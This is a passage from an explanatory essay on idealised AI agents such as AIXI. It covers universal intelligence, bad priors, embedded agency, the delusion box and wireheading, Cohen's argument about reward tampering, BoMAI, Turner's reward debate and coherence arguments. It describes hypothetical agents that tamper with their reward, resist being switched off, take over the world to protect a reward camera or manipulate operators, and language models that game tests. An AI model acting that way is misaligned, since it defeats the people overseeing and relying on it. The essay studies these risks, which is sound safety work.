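This sum doesn't depend on what the reward stands for. B could be the better way to make paperclips or the better treatment for malaria, depending on whether the reward measures paperclips or recovered patients. More computing power would let AIXI consider more programs and look further ahead, but it wouldn't add a step for judging whether paperclips are worth having. Nothing in the equation would make AIXI get bored with paperclips, however intelligent it is.

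Hutter made AIXI's reward a separate input, so he assumed from the start that capability and goals can vary separately. AIXI is therefore not independent evidence for the orthogonality thesis. But the equation does address one doubt about such thought experiments, that a description can seem coherent and still hide a contradiction. Readers can check AIXI's mathematics instead of trusting their imagination, as they must with the paperclip maximiser, although no one could build the agent it describes.

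AIXI has only one final goal, which is to receive a high total reward. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Hutter and Shane Legg explain that such a goal stays fixed but can be used to encourage many different behaviors. A dog may only ever want treats, but its owner can use them to teach it almost any trick. The danger is that an agent that wants the reward signal might tamper with it instead of doing the task.

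In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) expects people to provide the rewards, writing that humans will eventually be AIXI's environment and that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". But the equation doesn't specify that rewards come from people, and AIXI treats a person who hands them out like anything else that a program might describe.

The example also shows how AIXI can seem curious. Suppose it has two steps left instead of one. If it tries B and receives 1.0, it knows that the 5-bit program is right and chooses B again. If it receives 0.4, it switches to A. This plan has an expected total reward of 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.12. The best plan that starts with A has an expected total of only 1.02, because A gives the same reward under both programs, so AIXI learns nothing from it. B is now ahead by 0.10 instead of 0.02, mostly because trying it first shows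 AIXI which program is right. After the last reward, a curious person might still want to know which program was right, but AIXI would have no use for the information.

### A measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter use the same ingredients to define intelligence for any agent. They looked at how psychologists define it, and found that many definitions refer to success at some goal without specifying which. Their own informal definition is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is:

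Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent, π (pi), is a rule that determines its next action based on everything that has happened so far. The sum covers every environment μ (mu) that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

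The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it gets a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing in the others. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations scores higher, because it can pick up basic patterns almost anywhere. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. Legg and Hutter weren't sure how people would score, but they thought people might not do much better than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses.

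The measure takes an average because a single success can be luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each one, "Yes or no?" Whenever the player says yes, she gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes, but this time the man shoots her. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice given what she knew, even though a player who missed the pattern might have said no and lived.

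Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the definition "non-anthropocentric". The formula doesn't mention people or the things they are good at. But it gives simple environments more weight, which needs a justification, and Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments in the definition but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

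### Which programs are short

Even someone who accepts Occam's razor has to choose a programming language, because a program that is short in one language can be long in another. Suppose the two programs in the example are 3 and 6 bits long in a different language. Their probabilities become 8/9 and 1/9, and action B is worth (8/9) × 0.4 + (1/9) × 1.0, or about 0.47. AIXI now chooses A, even though its history, goal and unlimited computing power are the same as before.

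For an agent that only predicts, the choice of programming language makes little difference. A translation program can turn any program in one language into a program in the other, adding the same number of bits to each. Changing the language therefore changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. In 2003 Hutter thought that AIXI, too, depended only slightly on the choice of language.

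Twelve years later, Hutter helped to prove otherwise in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which shows that an agent that acts has no such guarantee. A weather forecaster finds out whether it rained regardless of what she predicted, but AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never discover that a different action would have been better.

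Suppose the programs in the example are 3 and 7 bits long, so the second has a probability of only 1/17. If AIXI has two steps left, trying B first is worth about 0.96 and choosing A twice is worth 1.00, so it chooses A twice and never learns what reward B would have given. With four steps left, trying B would be worthwhile again because AIXI would have more time to benefit from a good result, so a longer life can correct a mild bias.

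Leike and Hutter construct a programming language that keeps AIXI from learning better behaviour, however long it lives. They choose any routine that a computer can follow, such as always pressing the left button. The language then gives a very short program, and therefore a high probability, to a world that behaves normally as long as AIXI sticks to the routine but gives no reward ever again once it departs. In one version of the construction, this punishing world has a probability of about 99 per cent. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward for departing from the routine is at most about 0.0099, so AIXI presses the left button as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It never finds evidence against the punishing world, because that world looks exactly like the ordinary ones to an agent that keeps pressing left.

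They call this a dogmatic prior and write that fear of going to hell makes AIXI conform to an ideology. But fear is a human motive that the mathematics doesn't contain. A frightened person might pray, lose sleep or take a risk just to end the suspense, whereas AIXI multiplies a large probability by zero and compares the result with 0.01.

Another programming language makes AIXI indifferent to everything, provided it has a fixed lifespan and two possible actions at each step. Every program in this language starts with one extra bit for each step of AIXI's life. If a step's bit is 1, the program swaps the two actions before the environment receives them. All combinations of extra bits have the same weight, so whatever AIXI does, the environment is equally likely to receive either action. AIXI therefore rates every way of behaving as equally good, and what it does depends entirely on how it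 breaks ties.

Leike and Hutter show, in a result titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid", that AIXI's intelligence score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible if one language defines the measure and another defines the agent. With a suitable language, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

Leike and Hutter also examine an earlier claim that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The claim is true of every agent, because for any way of behaving there is a possible environment that rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes everything else. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of language.

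It is hard to define a natural language, one whose shortest programs don't produce bizarre worlds, so requiring AIXI to use one isn't a simple remedy. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify such languages by how short a program they need to simulate one another, but his method didn't single any out. Requiring a short translation from some standard language would still leave the standard to be chosen. It also wouldn't rule out every dogmatic language, since ordinary programs are only about seven bits longer in the one with the 99 per cent prior.

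Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own calculation recommends. Tor Lattimore's 2013 agent BayesExp does this, and on average its performance approaches the best possible from wherever it has ended up, whichever language it uses. But it has to take actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It could also meet this performance criterion by falling into a trap, where the best possible performance is very poor. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good criterion would be.

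So the phrase "a maximally intelligent agent" doesn't pick out a single agent, even in theory. This weakens arguments that start from what such an agent would surely discover or do, including arguments that it would discover morality. It doesn't weaken the point about motives, because whichever language is chosen, every AIXI, clever or stupid, adds up rewards without regard to what they stand for.

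### Chess with unlimited computing power

*Unbounded analysis* means working out what a program would do with computing power that no physical machine could have. Chess is the standard example of why people do it.

In the 1830s the showman Johann Mälzel exhibited the Turk, a chess-playing automaton with a man hidden inside. Edgar Allan Poe saw it in Richmond, Virginia, and in April 1836 he published an essay reasoning out how a concealed person operated it (History of Information). He was right about the Turk, but he also claimed that no machine could play chess, only a mind. He saw "no analogy, whatever" between the chess player and Charles Babbage's calculating machine (quoted in Ellison, 2017, *Poe Exposes Maelzel's Automated Chess Player, Part II*). He argued that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no particular move follows from a chess position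 and the opponent can reply as he likes.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon showed how a machine could deal with the opponent's freedom by considering every legal reply. In principle, a program could play perfectly by listing every possible game to the end, marking each as a win, a draw or a loss, and working backwards. On its own turn, it takes the move with the best result, and on the opponent's turn, it assumes the reply that is worst for the program. The list is finite because a game is drawn if fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move.

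Nobody will ever run a program that plays chess by checking every variation. Hsu (2013) summarises Shannon's estimate in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*. A typical position allows about 30 moves, so a move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs has about 10¹²⁰ variations. A computer that checked a billion billion variations every second would need 10¹⁰² seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Shannon therefore described programs that look a few moves ahead and estimate the value of a position, for example by counting pieces. Deep Blue beat the world champion after another 47 years of work and several new ideas.

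AIXI's equation has much the same structure as that of the perfect chess program. Both take the maximum over their own moves. The chess program assumes its opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program, while AIXI takes a weighted sum over all the replies its environment might give.

The argument for unbounded analysis is that Poe wouldn't have known what to make a machine do even if it were infinitely fast. Someone who can't say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power doesn't yet understand the problem, and can't solve it with less. Hutter similarly argues that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not by itself enable a machine to drive a car or survive in the wild, because those tasks are hard even to define properly. He offers AIXI as a definition of the general task.

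Yudkowsky writes that, given unlimited computing power, a page of Python code would be enough to build an evil superintelligence, but nobody knows how to program a benevolent one, even with that much power. If that is right, faster hardware won't solve the problem of giving a machine good goals.

Defenders of the method admit that it can go wrong, for example by assuming away the hard part of a problem. Suppose a researcher wants to know how an AI could safely design a more intelligent successor. She could imagine an AI that simulates the successor exactly and checks everything it will do. But that AI would need to be more powerful than its successor, and the original problem was how an AI could trust something more intelligent than itself.

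A researcher can also hide the hard part of a problem in an undefined term. For example, a chess programmer might write that the machine should choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness" and represent ideal goodness with a Greek letter. The paper would look rigorous, but the programmer would discover the gap when he tried to write code to calculate ideal goodness.

AIXI avoids the second mistake, because its equation specifies exactly what to calculate. But as an account of goals, it comes close to the first. AIXI receives its reward as a number, and the equation doesn't specify how to produce a number that goes up when, and only when, patients get better, which is the same problem the son had with the Outcome Pump.

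Mistakes can also go unnoticed for a long time when nobody can run the program. Fifteen years passed between Hutter's first paper on AIXI and the proof that a bad choice of language could make it useless. If people had been able to run AIXI, somebody might have found the problem sooner by seeing it press the left button over and over.

### An agent outside its world

No computer can carry out AIXI's calculation, because it requires knowing which programs will run forever without producing their next output, and there is no general way to tell this in advance. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

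Hutter also designed a version, AIXI*tl*, that considers only programs up to a length *l* and runs each for a limited time *t*. Its computing time is proportional to *t* × 2^*l*. For programs of up to 1,000 bits, about as much text as a short sentence, that means multiplying *t* by roughly 10³⁰¹. Like Shannon's perfect chess program, AIXI*tl* would need far more computation than a real computer can do.

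AIXI's list of possible worlds contains only environments that a computer could simulate. No computer can simulate AIXI, so AIXI has no accurate hypothesis about a world that contains itself or another AIXI.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain what AIXI leaves out. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold even one complete description of it in her head. She is made of the same material as everything around her, so she can improve herself and things can damage her.

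This difference limits how far AIXI can support the arguments about instrumental goals. AIXI can consider a program in which rewards stop after somebody presses a button, so it has a reason to prevent the press, much as the coffee robot does. But *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that AIXI assumes nothing in its environment can overwrite the rule it acts by. It can't represent an event that leaves it running but changes what it wants. Two of Bostrom's five instrumental goals, keeping one's final goals and becoming more intelligent, therefore don't apply to AIXI, even though it is supposed to illustrate superintelligence in its purest form.

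Emmy does have to think about herself, which is surprisingly hard. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants as much money as possible and can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, it assigns zero probability to taking the $5. The usual formula for what it would get by taking the $5 then requires dividing zero by zero.

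An agent that relies on logical proof can do even worse. Suppose it searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, and takes the $5 if it proves that doing so is better. In logic, any statement of the form "if X, then Y" is true when X is false. So if the agent takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. Löb's theorem implies that an agent that searches long enough will find a proof of this statement, take the $5 because of it, and so make the statement true. AIXI never has this problem, because it treats its next action as a free choice made from outside the world, not as a fact to predict.

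### Putting the agent inside

Hutter himself has been working on the problem with Wyeth. They study a variant called joint AIXI, which treats its own actions as part of the sequence it has to explain and assumes the same rules govern its actions and observations. Many people assumed this simple change would fail, but nobody had proved it.

If an adversary picks the actions, joint AIXI can fail to learn even a very simple environment that just repeats each action back. It isn't known whether joint AIXI would ever choose those actions on its own, so the failure may never occur in practice. After a standard adjustment that makes its probabilities add up to 1, joint AIXI eventually learns any computable environment that involves no chance.

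Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an approach from MIRI that uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. This lets an AIXI-like agent reason about a world that contains agents as powerful as itself. They are less convinced by a proposal from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the agent is just some of the bits in the computer that runs the universe. The proposal leaves nothing out, but it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

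*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. The paper's example is two identical copies of an AI playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

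Suppose each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that regards its choice as separate from the other's will defect, because it gets more that way whether the other cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). An agent that is certain its copy will do the same as it does compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. An agent that thinks the other will match its choice with probability *p* expects 3*p* from cooperating and 5 − 4*p* from defecting, so it cooperates when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

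Neither of the two copies cares about the other, though someone watching them cooperate might call them loyal. Each is still trying to get as much reward as it can for itself. Only its way of predicting the consequences of its choice has changed. Philosophers disagree about whether this way of choosing is rational, since one copy's decision doesn't cause the other's. Either way, an observer can't safely infer a friendly motive from the cooperation.

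Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent that favours short programs will expect the rest of its world to resemble it somewhat. A description of two similar agents can use the same code twice, so it is shorter than a description of two different ones. Such an ideal reasoner would therefore start with a slight tendency to assume that others are like itself, as people do when they imagine themselves in a machine's place. Unlike people, it would drop this assumption as soon as the evidence went against it.

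Wyeth continued with a July 2025 post on "unbounded embedded agency". As the phrase suggests, an agent can be part of its world and still be unrealistic in other ways. Wyeth and Hutter say the main serious limitation of the version with reflective oracles is that it still has unlimited computing power. Such an agent has little to gain from a better mind, so it is unclear what the theory implies about a machine that improves itself.

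## The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what agents modelled on AIXI would do if they could rewrite their own observations, including the rewards in them. They imagined a *delusion box*, a device between the agent and the rest of the world that alters the agent's observations using any program the agent gives it. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and a program for the box. An agent whose job is to fill a warehouse could make the box show it a full warehouse while the real one stayed empty.

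The box stands for any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward. According to *Delusion Box*, a short reference entry, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

### Four agents and one device

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that have unlimited computing power and learn and plan in the same way. The agents differ in their utility functions and in how they weigh the near and distant future.

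| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward number in each observation | Yes, to set the number to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to make the goal appear reached |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Yes, to produce a sequence it can always predict |
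| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible worlds as it can by some distant date | Not consistently, because the box teaches it nothing about the world behind it |

The reward-seeking agent can choose to use the box without being certain that it exists. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it does. If the box exists, using it gives the maximum reward of 1 per step, and not using it gives 0.5 on average. Using the box is worth at least 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 per step, even if the agent gets nothing when there is no box. Not using it is worth at most 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, even if the agent gets the maximum reward when there is no box, so the agent uses the box. In general, a probability above 1/(2 − *r*) is enough for the agent to use the box, where *r* is its average reward without the box.

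The goal-seeking agent needs even less evidence that the box exists, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. Suppose the real task takes 10 steps but the box could show a convincing fake finish in 3. The real finish is worth 1/2¹⁰ and the fake one 1/2³, so the agent will choose the fake once it puts the chance that the box exists above 1 in 128.

The prediction-seeking agent can program the box to show only zeros and then predict every observation correctly. The knowledge-seeking agent prefers observations that surprise it, because it learns most from them. It gains little from a box it programmed itself, since it already knows what the box will show.

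These results are less secure than the mathematics of AIXI. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that the arguments about the first three agents are not complete proofs, though Ring and Orseau write them formally. The argument about the knowledge-seeking agent applies to a version that already knows which world it is in, and Ring and Orseau expect, but do not prove, that the learning version would behave similarly. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that this result may depend on the box being unable to produce random observations that are all equally likely. Such noise is unpredictable, so a box that produced it might keep even this agent watching.

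### What the utility depends on

All four agents are equally capable, and none is fooled. The reward-seeking agent can know that the warehouse is empty, even though the name "delusion box" suggests a false belief. Its utility depends on the reward number, so the state of the warehouse matters to it only if it affects that number. Greater intelligence would help the agent find the box sooner but wouldn't give it a reason to leave the box alone.

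A paperclip maximiser would not use the box to show itself false pictures, because a picture of a paperclip is not a paperclip. Similarly, someone who wants her garden watered doesn't cover the window with a photograph of a wet lawn, because she knows the plants would still be dry. Hibbard proposes building agents along these lines by computing their utility from a model of the world that they infer from their observations.

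This works only if the model is accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol for a hairdryer and shooting himself. He argues that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than by deceiving themselves.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI, because it behaves as its designers intended. Such an agent could still be unsafe, since one that seeks only knowledge might cut off a city's water supply to find out what happens. Hibbard also objects that its utility function is very specialised, whereas designers will want agents that do many jobs.

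### The comparison with drugs

Researchers often call this behaviour *wireheading*, after the idea of stimulating the brain directly through a wire. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent's use of the box to human drug use. In both cases, a signal that normally accompanies something useful can occur without it. The box can produce the reward for a full warehouse without the goods, just as a drug can produce some of the effects of a success that never happened.

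The comparison to drug use misleads readers if they also imagine how a drug feels. Nothing in the agent's equations represents pleasure or craving. People get used to a drug, and many wish they could stop. The agent's thousandth reward of 1 counts as much as its first, and it has no other goal that would make it regret using the box.

Ring and Orseau also point out that the reward-seeking agent doesn't lose its ability to reason or to perceive the world, since it can change the reward and leave the rest of each observation alone. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer perceive the world. Ring and Orseau think these two are more like human drug users.

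The reward-seeking agent may even become more watchful. Ring and Orseau consider what happens if the environment can alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only possible alteration turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and makes the box show zero. The agent receives the maximum reward for as long as its original code survives, so its best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is survival. Like the coffee robot, it doesn't fear death, but it has a reason to look out for threats.

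The prediction-seeking agent faces a dilemma, because watching for threats means letting in observations it might fail to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, but survival isn't enough for it, since an agent can survive without learning anything.

### Taking over the source of reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that an advanced agent would tamper with its reward even if nobody gave it a device for doing so. People might send an agent a large reward to show that something in the world satisfies them, and the agent would have to work out what that is. It may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

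In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary display that always shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as either the number on the display or the number the camera reads. These have always been the same, so the agent's experience fits both explanations equally well.

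The agent could find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would then match the number on the paper, not the one on the display. From then on, it would try to control what the camera sees, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from removing the paper or switching the agent off. Cohen says that even if the agent were nearly certain of getting the maximum reward for a million years, it would take further precautions to reduce the remaining risk. He thinks its best strategy would be to take over the world and use all available resources to protect the camera.

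The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming preference for the explanation that its designers intended.
4. It can test the explanations cheaply.
5. Its possible actions include some way of gaining enough power to secure its reward.
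6. It can probably beat less capable opponents, including humans, if winning is possible.

This example shows how the first four work together. Suppose the display reads 0.6, and the agent loses one step's reward if it tests the paper. If the camera explanation is right, the agent can then get 1 instead of 0.6 at every later step. With 1,000 steps left and a 1 per cent chance that the explanation is right, the test has an expected benefit of 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.4 = 4, well above the 0.6 the agent would lose. With only five steps left, the expected benefit is 0.02, so the agent doesn't run the test. It also doesn't run the test if it has 1,000 steps left but gives the camera explanation a chance of one in a billion.

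The third assumption does not hold for every agent. Cohen gives the example of a chess program, for which "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than an explanation involving a computer on Earth and people evaluating the game. He thinks the assumption becomes plausible when an agent's work already requires it to understand computers and cameras. High capability supports the first two assumptions, but the third and fourth depend on the agent's design and situation.

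Cohen doubts that a weaker version of the argument applies to weaker agents. If an agent cannot take over and does something that looks bad, people will switch it off, so tampering would be a poor way to get long-term reward. This makes the argument hard to test. If Cohen is right, an agent might leave its reward alone only because it isn't yet powerful enough to tamper successfully, and people could learn little from its good behaviour about more capable agents.

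### A capable agent without ambition

Cohen has also worked on agents that would not seek power. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a variant of AIXI called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who asks it for help and gives it rewards. The episode ends when the operator leaves. BoMAI tries only to get as much reward as possible in the current episode.

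Suppose BoMAI could persuade the operator to start a company that would one day give it control of every computer on Earth. This would be very useful to a paperclip maximiser. BoMAI would gain nothing from it, because the operator can only start the company after leaving the room, and by then BoMAI has received all the reward it is trying to maximise. It can still learn from earlier episodes without trying to maximise reward in later ones.

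BoMAI learns to collect reward at least as well as a human mentor, who occasionally takes over for a whole episode. BoMAI is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from the mentor, and it does so less often over time. Learning from the mentor means BoMAI doesn't have to explore by trying dangerous actions itself.

The proof that BoMAI becomes unambitious depends on an additional assumption, which Cohen and colleagues test empirically. The proof also shows only that BoMAI eventually learns that events outside the room can't affect its reward. The room has to be secure as well. Cohen says in the interview that an agent with a one-hour limit might break the clock so the hour never ends. BoMAI might still manipulate the operator into giving it a high reward for a bad answer, though it would have no reason to influence what the operator does afterwards.

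BoMAI would need far too much computation to build, but that is no more an objection to it than to AIXI. Cohen and colleagues present BoMAI as an exception to instrumental convergence. It is a counterexample to the idea that extreme capability alone leads to ambition. An agent also needs a goal that more power would help it achieve, and BoMAI's designers arranged its goal and surroundings so that power outside the room doesn't help.

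### Reward as a signal and as a goal

Ring and Orseau defined their reward-seeking agent to want reward, but a modern AI system gets its goals from training. In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries different actions, and a training program adjusts it based on the resulting rewards. In 2022 Alexander Turner, who had worked on the power-seeking theorems, argued that these rewards shape a system but need not become what it wants.

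He gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to this, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot learns how the button works. If it pressed the button itself, it would strengthen its tendency to press buttons, and might stop collecting rubbish. A robot that has come to care about collecting rubbish therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

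Turner accepts that AIXI would maximise reward, but he knows of no real training method that produces systems that become more like AIXI as they improve. He also rejects the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects systems that get a lot of reward. If putting rubbish in the bin always brings reward, training selects as strongly for caring about the bin as for caring about reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their main goal.

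Cohen replies in the interview that a very capable agent has to discover what its task is. He imagines an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a long series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and it could tamper with that observation. He finds it implausible that a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to. He also says evolution is slow and responds only to situations that actually occur. It hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training program could use a model of the world to prepare a system for situations that haven't arisen.

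Cohen's reply is strongest for agents that continue to learn about their task while they work. *Two notions of a goal* notes that a system whose training stops before people start using it acts on what it has learned but no longer learns from reward, while humans do both throughout their lives. The type of training may matter too. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted online, reports that Gwern disagrees with Turner and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of training methods.

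A system might also come to want something very close to reward. *Reward button alignment* argues that the press of a reward button is noticeable and reliably comes just before the reward, so a system could easily learn to want the press itself. Turner's robot would then want to be near the button rather than the bin. Whether this happens depends on what the robot notices during training, so it can't be settled by the definition of reward or by the delusion box.

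### What language models do with their reward

Turner changed part of his argument in 2025. He had assumed that a system would develop other goals before it learned what reward was, but language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. If thoughts about getting reward occur early in reinforcement learning, the training could strengthen them. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it.

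In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner separates reward-seeking from finding loopholes in a task. A language model asked to write a program may store the answers that the tests check for. This often earns a high reward, but the model may only be trying to pass the tests. A reward-seeker in Turner's sense would choose reward without passing the tests over passing them without reward. One commenter thinks that o3, an OpenAI model, wants to "solve the task" in some coding situations and wouldn't short-circuit its reward if it could. The commenter adds that a model determined to solve the task no matter what could be dangerous for similar reasons.

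Turner's main evidence is an experiment published in 2024 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers tried to lead Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02 per cent, even though the reward function was clearly broken.

This is evidence against the claim that training with rewards automatically produces a system that grabs its reward whenever it can. But it doesn't show the model's motive. A model might leave its reward function alone because it doesn't care about reward, because it has learned not to tamper with code, or because it hasn't noticed the opportunity. Turner himself says that even a model's written reasoning is ambiguous, because the model may use "reward" just to mean doing well.

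He has described a result that would prove his prediction wrong. After ordinary training, without instructions or examples telling it to maximise reward, a model would have to choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. It would have to do so more than 70 per cent of the time, across many kinds of task, and also try to influence the reward signal. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a model that had never been given any text about AI to find out whether the training alone was responsible.

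## Language models tested against the picture of a maximiser

People can learn about real machines from the paperclip maximiser and AIXI only if machines behave more like these ideal agents as they become more capable, which is Laymon's condition. Omohundro thought they would, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Philosophers have since examined this reasoning, which they call the *coherence argument*, and AI researchers have begun to test whether language models behave as it predicts.

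### The money pump

Suppose a collector prefers painting A to painting B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap a painting for one she prefers. She owns A. A dealer offers her C in exchange for A and $1, then B for C and $1, and then A for B and $1. She sees each swap as an improvement and accepts all three, which leaves her with A again and $3 poorer. Philosophers call this a *money pump* because the dealer can repeat it until she runs out of money. If she had ranked A first, B second and C third, she would have kept A and her money.

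To act like a maximiser, an agent needs more than a consistent ranking, because it also has to deal with chance. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, a philosophy paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, lists four conditions that together are enough:

1. *Completeness.* Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity.* If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
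3. *Continuity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the risk of C is small enough, but not when the risk is large enough.
4. *Independence.* If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, whatever it would get otherwise.

Mathematicians have proved that an agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, even if it never calculates that value. According to the coherence argument, somebody could exploit an agent that broke any of the conditions, as the dealer exploits the collector. Proponents conclude that advanced AI will act like a maximiser, because developers will put enormous effort into making AI competent and a competent system would not let itself be exploited.

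### Objections to the coherence argument

Bales rejects both premises. Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that refuses to accept any risk of C will pay a penny to avoid it, whether the risk is 10 per cent or 0.001 per cent. This may be foolish, but each penny buys a lower risk, so the agent doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss as the collector does. A machine that regarded some outcome as infinitely bad might well behave like this.

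He also doubts that competent systems must be immune to money pumps. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y from best to worst, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the board's preferences are circular, like the collector's. Companies compete fiercely and still use majority voting, presumably because circular preferences rarely harm them or because voting has other advantages.

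Like Bostrom, Bales points out that an inconsistent agent may never meet anyone able to exploit it. Consistent preferences also would not protect an AI from someone who lies to it, threatens it or knows more about the stock market. Consistency takes computing power, and developers could instead put the same effort into teaching the AI about finance. Bales still accepts the weaker claim that development will push AI systems closer to maximising, especially in situations that they often meet or in which somebody is likely to exploit them.

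Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in 2018. He argued that knowing a machine is perfectly coherent would not help us predict its behaviour. Perhaps the collector likes to have C on Monday, B on Tuesday and A on Wednesday, and thinks $3 a fair price for the variety. She then has a consistent utility function, and the trades give her what she wants. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains the general point: whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates that exact history highest. For example, a fridge magnet maximises a utility function that gives 1 to staying on the fridge and 0 to everything else.

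Shah concluded that coherence doesn't imply *goal-directed* behaviour, roughly behaviour that reliably makes certain outcomes more likely. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, an online reply, accepts that his argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directedness. Grace (2021) also disagrees with him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that coherence arguments may discourage some behaviour even though they permit it.

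The objection still allows predictions about a system if something is known about what its utility function covers. Bales gives the example of a function that adds 1 for every game of chess won, wherever and whenever it is played. A system with that function might well behave like Omohundro's chess robot. So the coherence argument can't replace evidence about what AI systems prefer. Bales suggests studying current techniques, assuming that more advanced systems will be developed from them.

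### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

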